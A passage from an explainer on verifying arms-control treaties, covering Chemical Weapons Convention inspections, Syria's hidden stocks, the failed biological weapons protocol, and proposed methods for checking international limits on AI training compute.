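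In a separate analysis, Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined who carries out inspections under 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. Under bilateral treaties, states inspect each other in 95 percent of cases, and international organisations supply the inspectors in only 5 percent. That second figure rises to 47 percent under treaties with many members. A central body saves those members from arranging hundreds of mutual visits, and its conclusions are harder for a suspected cheat to dismiss as a rival's propaganda.

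International inspectors use remote monitoring, such as cameras, seals and sensors that send back data, eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. Part of this difference is probably due to what they monitor. Plutonium can stay in storage under a camera for years, and a seismic station can monitor for explosions continuously, but a missile crew must be able to move its weapons without a foreign camera following them. Rival states also watch each other from a distance, using their own satellites. All ten clauses in the database that protect such surveillance from interference, and all seven bans on concealment, come from bilateral treaties.

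## How is the chemical weapons ban verified in an industry with lawful uses?

Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on uranium and plutonium, which few factories handle, but many ingredients of poison gas also go into dyes, plastics and pesticides. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore bans chemicals according to their purpose instead of banning a list of substances. A toxic chemical, or an ingredient for making one, counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, policing and protection against gas.

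The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose, so a waterworks may use chlorine but a bomb may not contain it. Police may use the tear gas CS on a crowd, but soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains that a chemical doesn't have to be on a list to count as a weapon, so a government can't escape the ban by inventing a new poison. Inspectors can see what a plant makes and how much, but not what the chemicals are for. The convention uses lists of chemicals to tell them where to look.

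### Schedules, declarations and visits

The lists, called schedules, rank chemicals by how dangerous they are and how much lawful industry needs them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague employs the inspectors. The last column of the table comes from the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

| Group | Example | Lawful use | Amount a site must declare | Inspections in 2025 |
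|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | Research and testing of protective gear | More than 100 grams a year made in a research laboratory | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Inks and dyes | More than 1 tonne a year made, processed or consumed | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, a choking gas of the First World War | Plastics | More than 30 tonnes a year made | 10 |
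| Other organic chemicals | Isopropyl alcohol, an ingredient of sarin | Disinfectants and solvents | More than 200 tonnes a year made | 130 |

A state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. Thresholds within Schedule 2 vary, and a plant must declare as little as 1 kg of BZ, a drug that causes delirium. The last group covers chemicals outside the schedules. The negotiators included it because a plant that makes pesticides can sometimes switch to making nerve agents, even if it has never handled a listed chemical. The threshold for this group falls to 30 tonnes for chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements found in many chemical weapons.

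Each member must set up a national authority and pass laws that require companies to report to it. Each year, the authority sends the OPCW a report on the past year and a forecast for the next. Britain, for example, filed its report for 2024 on 18 March 2025 and its forecast of Schedule 1 work in 2026 on 20 August 2025, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act Annual Report 2025*.

Inspectors check whether these declarations are accurate and whether anyone is diverting chemicals, according to an American Chemical Society summary of the rules. A Schedule 2 plant gets at least 48 hours' notice of a visit that can last four days. Schedule 3 plants and those in the last group get five days' notice of a one-day visit. Inspectors tour the plant, compare its records and stocks with the declaration, and look for equipment that doesn't fit the declared product, such as unusually heavy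 ventilation. They may also take samples.

More than 80 states have plants that fall under these rules, according to Diplomat Magazine. More than 4,000 plants are open to inspection, and inspectors made 200 visits across 39 states in 2025. Coverage is thinnest in the last group. If it contains about 4,000 plants and inspectors choose 130 a year at random, a given plant has a 28 percent chance of a visit within ten years. The OPCW doesn't choose entirely at random, which improves the odds of reaching a suspicious plant. Routine visits still do more to keep declarations honest than to catch a determined cheat, because a government could reasonably expect to misuse one obscure factory for years without an inspection.

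### How a plant keeps its secrets

Chemical companies may worry that inspections will expose their trade secrets to competitors. Inspectors who study a plant's temperatures, pressures and catalysts could learn a process that took years to develop. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore allows managed access, which lets the host hide what the inspectors don't need to see. The host may cover equipment and control panels, remove papers and switch off computers. It may let the inspectors pick a few rooms at random instead of opening a whole building, or limit sample analysis to checking for scheduled chemicals. If the host refuses access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern in another way.

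Suppose a company uses a secret catalyst to make a flame retardant, and inspectors want to know whether the reactor has made an ingredient of sarin. The company covers the control panel and gives them a sample. Their instrument compares the sample with a library of weapons chemicals and displays only the matches, so the inspectors get an answer without learning the recipe. However, an instrument set up this way won't report a new nerve agent that isn't in the library.

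These protections helped win over private industry. The American chemical industry's trade association advised the negotiators and supported ratification. From 1988 governments ran trial inspections at working plants, which let companies find problems while they could still influence the rules. Companies also wanted to repair their reputation after Western firms sold Iraq ingredients for poison gas in the 1980s, and the treaty's trade restrictions threatened exports from any country that stayed out.

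The chemical ban's main addition to the nuclear record is its experience inspecting private industry. The International Atomic Energy Agency mostly inspects facilities that governments own or closely license. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit thousands of commercial plants whose owners make ordinary goods and have nothing to do with weapons, and those owners have tolerated the inspections for almost three decades.

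### Destroying the declared stockpiles

The old arsenals were easier to verify because inspectors only had to watch the weapons being destroyed until none were left. A team stayed at each destruction plant while it ran. The inspectors checked the munitions against the owner's declaration, followed them from storage into the plant, monitored instruments and cameras, and sampled the waste to confirm that the poison was gone.

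Eight states declared and destroyed 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, of which 70,493 tonnes belonged to the most dangerous category, according to NACWC, India's national authority for the convention. Russia finished in September 2017. The United States finished last, on 7 July 2023, when workers in Kentucky destroyed a rocket containing sarin. Both had missed the final deadline of April 2012, but the other members asked them for new timetables and progress reports instead of punishing them. They could be patient because inspectors could see that the work was continuing.

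Japan has not yet destroyed all the chemical munitions its army abandoned in China during the Second World War. By the end of January 2026, it had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 items declared so far. The 72,304 tonnes also exclude any weapons that governments hid.

### Syria's hidden weapons

When Syria joined the convention in 2013, it declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 26 sites. Foreign ships had carried the declared chemicals out of the country by June 2014, despite a civil war. But inspectors soon found that the declaration didn't match their samples and interviews. They eventually listed 26 issues and had settled only seven by March 2026. They also came to suspect that the weapons programme had used more than 100 other sites.

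Syrian forces kept using chlorine, which Syria could lawfully own, and sarin, which it claimed to have given up. Investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW blamed the government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. As part of their evidence, they matched impurities in the sarin to an ingredient that Syria had surrendered three years earlier. Syria's declaration, though incomplete, had made that comparison possible.

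Russia vetoed the renewal of this joint team in November 2017. The following June, the convention's members voted to let the OPCW name those responsible for attacks in Syria. Its investigators name a party when they have "reasonable grounds" to believe it carried out an attack, which is a lower standard than a criminal court requires. In 2020 they blamed the Syrian air force for attacks in March 2017, the first time OPCW staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. In January 2026 they attributed a 2016 attack on Kafr Zeita, which injured 35 people, to a government helicopter.

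The OPCW was slow to penalize Syria. In 2020 its Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons, and Syria ignored the deadline. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any member. i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* calls the penalty "largely symbolic". The United States had already bombed Syrian targets in 2017, and again with Britain and France in 2018. None of these measures made President Bashar al-Assad reveal his stocks.

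Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors into places he had kept closed. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets (Associated Press, *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). Syrian officials counted 54 aerial bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions that resembled those used in known attacks (Karabacak and Demir, *Syria says Assad-era chemical weapons remnants found*, 2026). The find showed that the inspectors had been right to doubt Syria's declaration for 12 years and that they could do little about their doubts while Assad ruled.

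Inspectors can face difficulties even when a government cooperates. In January 2026 they went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 cylinders that might have been chemical weapons. They had asked the authorities to leave the cylinders in place, but on arrival they learned that the cylinders had been removed five weeks earlier. Officials said a local scrapyard had destroyed them. Syria promised to investigate.

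The OPCW restored Syria's vote in July, according to Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). In August, inspectors confirmed the destruction of 42 bombs, which Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) describes as the first such work in Syria since 2014.

A budget shortfall now threatens the OPCW's remaining work. By late November 2026 the organisation was missing a quarter of its annual budget, mainly because the United States had not paid its full dues, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). Sabrina Dallafior, who became director-general in July, ordered a pause in operations in December, including trips to Syria. She warned that planned operations would also stop from 1 January if members didn't pay soon, according to Kommersant's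 *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026). The OPCW had planned 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027.

### Poisonings and tear gas

Six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. The same poison later killed a woman named Dawn Sturgess. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, one of the Novichok agents developed by Soviet scientists, but did not say who had used it. Britain relied on police work and intelligence to accuse Russia, which denied the accusation.

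In 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight in Siberia. The OPCW found a Novichok-type agent in samples taken from him in a Berlin hospital, and 55 states condemned the attack, according to 45eNord.ca's *Empoisonnement au Novitchok et attaques au sarin* (2020). The exact chemical was not on the treaty's schedules. The OPCW discussed sending a team to Russia but never reached an agreement to do so. Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later, five European governments said that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a poison first found in a South American frog. Fernando Arias, the OPCW's director-general at the time, replied that any poison used to kill counts as a chemical weapon, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory.

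Laboratory tests can identify a poison much more easily than they can establish who used it. A government could make the few grams needed for an assassination in a small laboratory, and nothing would show up in industrial records. The convention's factory inspections are aimed instead at arsenals large enough for war.

In Ukraine, the OPCW has confirmed the presence of the tear gas CS in several battlefield samples. Ukraine went further in a November 2026 report, saying that a Russian drone dropped a tear gas grenade on its soldiers in September 2024. The investigators relied partly on a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel (Quell, 2026, *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops*). Ukraine also claims more than 14,000 similar incidents, a count the OPCW has not verified. Russia denies using banned chemicals and accuses Ukraine of using them.

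The OPCW has standing authority to identify attackers only in Syria. Arias told the Executive Council in March 2026 that its members must decide case by case for any other country. In November, 34 states and the European Union called for the OPCW to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Ukraine, according to Reuters' *Dozens of countries call on Russia*.

Russia has faced diplomatic and economic penalties. Western governments expelled many of its diplomats after the Salisbury attack, and the European Union has sanctioned 25 people and six companies over chemical weapons in general, according to *Ukraine elected to Organization for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*. In 2019 the members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1, with Russia's agreement. Russia lost its seat on the Executive Council in 2023 by a single vote, and its support has since fallen from 65 votes to 46, according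 to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote* (2026). If the accusations about Ukraine are correct, these penalties have not changed Russia's conduct. In November 2026 Britain told the members that Russia was the gravest threat to the convention (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*).

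### Why has nobody demanded a challenge inspection?

The convention has a tool for suspected cheating that no member is known to have used. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, whether or not that state has declared it. The text of Article IX, published in US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, urges governments to try consultation first but preserves their right to demand an inspection. It would work roughly as follows:

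1. The accuser names the site and explains its concern to the OPCW.
2. The Executive Council has 12 hours to block the request, which takes three-quarters of its members, or 31 of 41. No single state has a veto.
3. The accused state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land.
4. The two sides negotiate over the area to search while the inspectors monitor vehicles leaving it. The state must let them in within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.
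5. The inspectors have up to 84 hours inside, and the host can use managed access.

The threat of a challenge inspection may have discouraged large-scale production at civilian plants, since a factory is hard to empty in a few days. But deterrence doesn't fully explain why no country has ever requested one. Syria kept hidden weapons despite the threat, and the United States has repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention without asking for an inspection. If American officials believed their own accusations, they thought deterrence had already failed and still chose not to request one.

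Political risk explains this restraint better. An accuser may have to reveal how it learned about a site. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the evidence has been moved, the accused state can claim to have been cleared. It can also demand an inspection in return. The United States is badly placed to insist on access because a 1998 US law lets the President refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. According to the Office of Justice Programs, 28 experts from eight countries met in Washington in 2002 to work through the logistical, communications and political problems a challenge inspection could raise.

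The tool also has practical weaknesses. The notice and the negotiation together can give a state five days to clean up, which may not be enough to hide a production line but is plenty to empty a small laboratory. In the Russian poisonings, the accusers would also have had to name a site to inspect. Some chose a milder procedure instead. In October 2021, 45 states used Article IX to send Russia written questions about Navalny, and Russia replied with questions of its own.

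Timidity alone is a less convincing explanation for the lack of a challenge inspection in Syria. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested one instead of bombing Syria in April 2018. One target was a research centre at Barzah, near Damascus, where OPCW inspectors had seen no prohibited activity the previous November. But the agreement under which Syria disarmed had already given the OPCW the right to inspect sites that other members named, so a challenge inspection would have added little legal power. The inspectors lacked reliable information and safe roads, and the Syrian government was not honest with them.

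No single reason explains in every case why governments don't request challenge inspections, but the political consequences of an accusation seem to matter most when the accuser suspects a particular site, and the weakness of the inspections when it doesn't. Disuse may also prolong itself, because the first government to demand an inspection will seem to be making an extraordinary accusation. Masterson (2021), writing for the Arms Control Association, urged members to "establish a precedent for challenge inspections". A friendly state could help by accepting one over a minor question, which would make later requests seem more normal.

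### The biological ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention also defines what it bans by purpose. In 1995, after the Soviet Union's secret programme was revealed, the convention's members began to negotiate a protocol that would add declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected violations. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had drafted a compromise of about 200 pages. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected it and said redrafting could not fix it. The talks required consensus and ended the following month without an agreement.

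The American government argued that inspecting biological facilities would not catch cheats but could expose defensive research and trade secrets. The first claim had a sound technical basis. A chemical arsenal takes tonnes of material, so a reporting threshold can exempt small users and still catch preparations for war. But a few germs can multiply into a large stock within days, so no amount is small enough to safely go unreported. A laboratory can also destroy its cultures quickly when it hears that inspectors are coming.

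The United States also had secrets to protect. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small germ factory from commercial parts. The agencies described both projects as defensive research. The American drug industry, unlike the chemical industry, opposed routine visits. A drug company's most valuable possession may be a strain of microbe, which a visitor could carry away on a swab.

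The United States was one obstacle to the protocol, and a dispute over export controls was another. China, India, Iran and others wanted Western governments to relax their controls on biological equipment in return for accepting inspections, and those governments refused. Supporters of the protocol still thought that most countries would have settled if Washington had stayed in the talks. They accepted that the checks would miss some violations but wanted declarations that investigators could question. American officials thought that weak checks were worse than none because they would create false confidence. Syria's record partly supports the protocol's defenders. Its chemical declaration was false, but inspectors used the contradictions in it to show that the government was hiding something, and few governments mistook it for proof that Syria had disarmed.

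## How could a limit on AI training compute be checked?

A simple treaty might have a single rule banning undeclared training runs above a certain amount of compute. Governments already use similar thresholds at home. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers who use more than 10^25 FLOP to train a general-purpose model. But regulators rely on the developers' own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the European Union, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says self-reporting cannot replace outside oversight. A rival state would have even more reason than a regulator to doubt the figures.

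Inspectors would need to find out where the chips are, what the declared chips are doing, and whether anyone has undeclared ones. They would need all three answers because even a complete record of one data centre is little evidence of compliance if its owner has another, undeclared one.

### Six layers of verification

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, interviewed 18 experts and looked for ways to check such claims without exposing models, data or code. They consider projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, and describe six layers of verification, each a set of methods that could, if complete, verify compliance on its own.

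| Layer | How it would work | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps a protected record of what it has run | A supplier may have tampered with the chip, and owners may have to replace insecure ones |
| Network taps | Devices intercept the data that chips send each other, for comparison with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chip |
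| Analog sensors | Meters record physical signs such as power use, and a secure computer repeats some of the declared work | Both sides must trust the secure computer |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations in confidence | A violation may involve only a few loyal people |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Employees may lie without getting caught |
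| National intelligence | Each state uses its own spies, satellites and intercepted messages | Other countries may find the evidence hard to check |

The six layers are meant to back each other up. If each had a 30 percent chance of catching a violation, and they failed independently, there would be an 88 percent chance that at least one would catch it. In practice, some would fail together. For example, a government that confined a secret project to a small group of loyal staff would weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

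The three layers that depend on people need little new technology, so states could use them soonest. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them. They also warn that verification can do harm, for example by exposing secrets or concentrating power among those who run the system.

### Where are the chips?

New chips are the easiest to track because they pass through few factories. TSMC, which makes most advanced processors, also does most of the specialised packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, produce that memory, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these companies' plants could enter each chip's serial number in a register and follow the chip through testing and packaging to a declared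 data centre. Ansari thinks engineers could build such a register without fundamental research.

Chips that companies already own are harder to trace. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted about 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, but might still fail to trace about a million. Epoch AI had located the data centres for 15 percent of all the chips, although it had looked only for the largest sites.

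Once a state has declared its data centres, inspectors can visit them, count the chips and install cameras to check whether any are removed. Nuclear inspectors monitor stored plutonium in a similar way, using seals and cameras. Scher and Thiergart think states could start these inspections immediately (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024). However, the inspections require many inspectors, and the host state must let them in.

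A remote check could replace some of these visits. A server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. A reply that reached a server in Tokyo in that time couldn't have come from a chip in Beijing, about 2,100 kilometres away. The owner can delay a reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't speed it up.

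This method reveals only a chip's rough location, which may suit a government that doesn't want to disclose exactly where its data centres are. Its main weakness is that anyone who extracts the chip's secret key can respond in the chip's place from somewhere else. Inspectors also can't learn from the check what the chip is doing.

### What are the declared chips doing?

Scher and Thiergart recommend compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of everything its chips do and inspectors check it. The operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

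The lower the threshold, the more complete this register has to be. A data centre with 32,000 chips can supply about 69 million chip-hours in 90 days. A chip with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second can perform at most 3.6 × 10^18 operations in an hour. To be safe, inspectors should assume that any hidden run would use the chips at full speed.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Chip-hours for a hidden run that reaches it | Share of the data centre's time that inspectors must account for |
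|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 27.8 million | More than 60% |
| 10^25 | 2.8 million | More than 96% |
| 10^24 | 0.28 million | More than 99.6% |

Inspectors could therefore tolerate large gaps in the register under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, but almost none under a limit of 10^24. They would also have to confirm that the chips did the work recorded in the register, which they could do in several ways.

Monitoring network traffic could help inspectors check a limit, because chips that train a large model together have to exchange data constantly. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a hash of all the traffic that enters or leaves a data centre, with the time. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from data. Any change to the data changes the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the data from it. The operator would later have to show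 that its declared work matches the recorded hashes. This would help inspectors establish what the chips ran, but they would still have to decide whether the treaty allowed it.

States could add taps to existing chips, and some designs don't need a processor that both sides trust. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* outlines one that instead controls how information moves in and out of the system. However, Baker and colleagues say that using the traffic from a group of chips to prove the chips ran only the declared work is still an unsolved problem.

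**Power and other physical signs.** Training has a distinctive pattern of power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari cites programs that used such signs to recognise AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. But nobody has systematically tested these programs against operators trying to fool them. They could also raise false alarms in honest data centres. If they mistook 5 percent of other jobs for training, a data centre that ran 1,000 such jobs would face about 50 false alarms.

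*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines a more direct signal, the electric current flowing into a chip. It cites recordings from NVIDIA's H200 chips that include periods of training hidden inside declared "serving" (answering users' requests). Tests on hidden training are more useful for a treaty than tests on cooperative operators.

One way to check a limit is to re-run part of the training. A developer can save snapshots of the model as it trains and record which data it used between one snapshot and the next. Inspectors choose some of the stretches between snapshots at random. For each one, a secure computer starts from the first snapshot, repeats the training on the same data and checks that the result matches the second.

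If a run has 1,000 segments and 50 are false, inspectors who re-run 60 segments have about a 96 percent chance of picking at least one false one, using only 6 percent of the original compute. But the computer may not reproduce each result exactly, so inspectors have to accept small differences, which a cheat could try to exploit. Baker and colleagues want better tests for code and data designed to deceive this kind of check. *Training Witnesses* (2026) offers a related method that checks a record of the training against an algorithm the developer declared beforehand, and rejects the record if the finished model doesn't match a hash in it.

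**Features built into the chip.** NVIDIA's H100, an AI chip, already has counters that record its operations. They exist to help engineers find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against cheating because owners can access them through the chip's internal software. Another design would spread thousands of small circuits across the chip, each of which would count down an allowance and stop the chip when it ran out. These would take up less than 1 percent of an H100's circuitry, but Ansari doubts that circuits so small could resist attack.

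A third design, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), places a separate processor between the AI chip and everything else, inside an enclosure that erases its secret keys if anyone opens it. The processor could count operations, save samples of the chip's memory and control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. But it could slow the AI chip down, since all the chip's data would have to pass through it.

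Inspectors may not need to identify every task if they can make forbidden training impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting a group of, for example, 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside. The chips could still answer users' questions, because text takes up little capacity, but they could not efficiently exchange the much larger updates that groups of chips must share to train a model together. Ansari is less hopeful, because newer training methods need far less communication. Some start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents.

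### Checking a claim without seeing the secrets

The transparency-security trade-off is severe for a leading AI model. If a rival copied the file that contains the model's internal numbers, it would gain the result of the training without doing it. The inspected state therefore wants to prove a narrow claim, such as "this run used less than 10^25 FLOP", and reveal nothing else. A check that combines several of the methods above might go like this:

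1. While the run is under way, a device on the data centre's network records hashes of the traffic and gives the inspectors only the hashes and times.
2. After the run, the inspectors choose several segments at random.
3. The developer loads the snapshots, code and data for those segments into a small group of computers that both states guard.
4. These computers repeat the work, compare it with the hashes and count the operations.
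5. The inspectors learn only whether the segments match and how many operations they contain.

The developer can't replace the data later, because new data would produce a different hash. The inspectors never see the model. Lawfare describes the general principle, in which one side runs agreed code on its private data and the other sees only the result but can confirm that the right code ran on the right data.

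The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, points out that even an inspector standing beside a computer can learn almost nothing about its calculations without special tools. It finds that some of these tools already work on a limited scale for less sensitive tasks. Recent NVIDIA chips offer confidential computing, which keeps code and data in a protected area that even the computer's owner can't read. Highly sensitive work would need much better security. In April 2026 Ansari reported that confidential computing on these chips still didn't cover jobs that ran on several chips at once. The largest training runs use thousands of chips.

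The small group of guarded computers is also a weak point, because each state would have to put some of its most valuable files there. Scher and Thiergart call such mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order". A government might refuse the check because it feared that its rival had hidden a recording device in the building. Even the timing and volume of traffic may reveal something about how a laboratory works, a risk Daley raised about compliance reports in general.

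### What could a determined state defeat?

Ansari compares three kinds of cheater. A company that wants to avoid a rule would mostly attack software, which existing protections can make difficult. A well-funded criminal or private group might also measure a chip's power use to steal its keys, or disturb its electricity supply to make it skip a check. A state has specialised laboratories that can open a chip and alter its circuits.

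Even a state would take too long to modify thousands of chips by opening them one by one. Ansari considers tampering at the design stage or in the factory more serious, because a single hidden flaw could affect every chip a plant produces. The United States and China would therefore each find it hard to trust chips or monitoring devices that the other had designed or built.

Ansari therefore recommends hardware that would show signs of tampering, as nuclear seals do, but does not expect it to resist every attack. A damaged device in a data centre would give inspectors grounds to demand an explanation, though it would not prove that a forbidden run had taken place. This approach works less well against tampering at the factory, because the device would look undamaged.

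The two countries might trust a device more if they had tested it together. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, discuss how the two countries could advance research that both trust. Their joint paper of 24 November 2026, by researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere, sets out three complementary approaches:

- Oversight-based verification, which would most naturally include inspections and audits.
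- Proof-based verification, which fits hashes, re-running and other ways to prove a claim without revealing the data behind it.
- Infrastructure-based verification, which fits chip features, sensors and network equipment.

Shih and colleagues also ask how to turn broad aims for AI into claims that can be checked. Inspectors can check a compute limit stated in FLOP, for example, but not a promise to develop AI safely. The researchers say some methods are more developed than others, and that the methods still need research, testing and discussions with officials and industry. The paper doesn't commit either government to anything.

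### Are there undeclared chips?

Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden sites the hardest part of the problem. If inspectors track every new chip, they need to find hidden stocks only once, when the treaty starts. But a government that expects a treaty could set chips aside beforehand.

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts, fits into roughly 2,000 square metres and needs rows of cooling towers or other large machinery. Cooling towers are unusual on a building that small. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have them. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or hotel. A site with 100 H100s fits inside a shipping container and has no distinctive equipment outside.

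This limit of about 10,000 chips comes mainly from a test of one program that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. The test can't show what an intelligence agency might find, and it included no deliberately hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could escape detection if a state tried hard enough to hide them.

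Electricity records also become less useful as sites get smaller. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide probably use more than 10 megawatts, though this may be an undercount. Investigators would have to distinguish these sites from cryptocurrency mines, paper mills, chip factories and other businesses that use power around the clock. A data centre using 0.1 megawatts, enough for 100 H100s, is one of millions of mid-sized commercial customers.

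Whether these gaps matter depends on how high the limit is. The table shows how long hidden sites of different sizes would take to reach three possible limits if their H100s ran at 40 percent of top speed.

| Hidden chips | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 293 days |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 293 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 293 days | 8 years | 80 years |

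If satellites reliably find sites with more than 10,000 chips, they can help a lot in enforcing a limit of 10^26 FLOP. They are little help with a limit of 10^24, which a developer could break within a month using 1,000 hidden chips. A developer might also split a single run across several small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals for AI agreements and found that four set specific limits, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The lower limits leave more room for error about which models are dangerous, but inspectors would find them much harder to enforce.

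Employees may be the best source of information on smaller sites, since people have to buy the chips, connect the power and maintain the machines. A whistleblower could reveal a site that looks ordinary from above, as an exiled opposition group did with Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. But smaller sites employ fewer people, so leaks are also less likely.

### A complete draft treaty

In November 2025 four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that fears advanced AI could cause human extinction, published the full text of a possible agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is meant to stop anyone from building AI that far exceeds human abilities until people know how to do so safely. It would therefore go well beyond the simple rule against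 undeclared training runs.

| Type of run | Compute (FLOP) | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Up to 10^22 | No report or approval |
| New model | Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Report, approval and monitoring |
| New model | More than 10^24 | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model | More than 10^23 | Ban |

By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24 FLOP in training, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below what these models had used, partly because nobody can predict how much compute will produce a dangerous model. They would also restrict research that could make training more efficient. The treaty's technical body could grant exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

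**Monitoring of training.** Before a run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to report its code, its data and the compute it planned to use. The run could begin only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had both approved it in writing, and it could use only methods on an approved list. Inspectors could examine the data under supervision but not take any away. The technical body could request copies of the model and order a pause. This would give both governments far more access than the check with hashes described above, so it depends more on their willingness to reveal secrets.

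**Control of chips.** Each state would have 120 days to move every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared sites and submit a register of the chips' locations and serial numbers. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would have to certify the destruction of broken chips, so that nobody could report a working chip as scrap. A single large server of the newest type, with 72 chips, would exceed the 16-H100 limit.

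**Institutions.** An Executive Council would set policy, and a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the inspections. The council would start with the United States and China as members and act only by consensus. Either member could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the body's director-general could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Both countries would also keep using their own intelligence agencies.

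The council would also approve challenge inspections. On its own, the consensus rule would let either country block an inspection of its own sites, whereas the chemical weapons ban requires three-quarters of its council to stop one. Scher and colleagues have a practical reason for giving both countries a veto, since neither is likely to join a body that the other can use against it. But the veto would do the most harm in the kind of dispute the treaty is meant to settle. Taiwan also needs a special arrangement because TSMC is based there. The draft suggests that it could accept inspections without becoming a party, as it does for its nuclear facilities.

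### How long would 16 chips take?

Groups of 16 or fewer H100s could stay outside the monitored sites. Scher and colleagues write that 16 H100s would take "around one week" to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which monitoring begins. They give an H100's speed as 989 × 10^12 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for AI training.

1. Sixteen chips can perform 16 × 989 × 10^12, or about 1.58 × 10^16, operations per second.
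2. To perform 10^22 operations, they need 10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16), or about 632,000 seconds.
3. That is 7.3 days at full speed.

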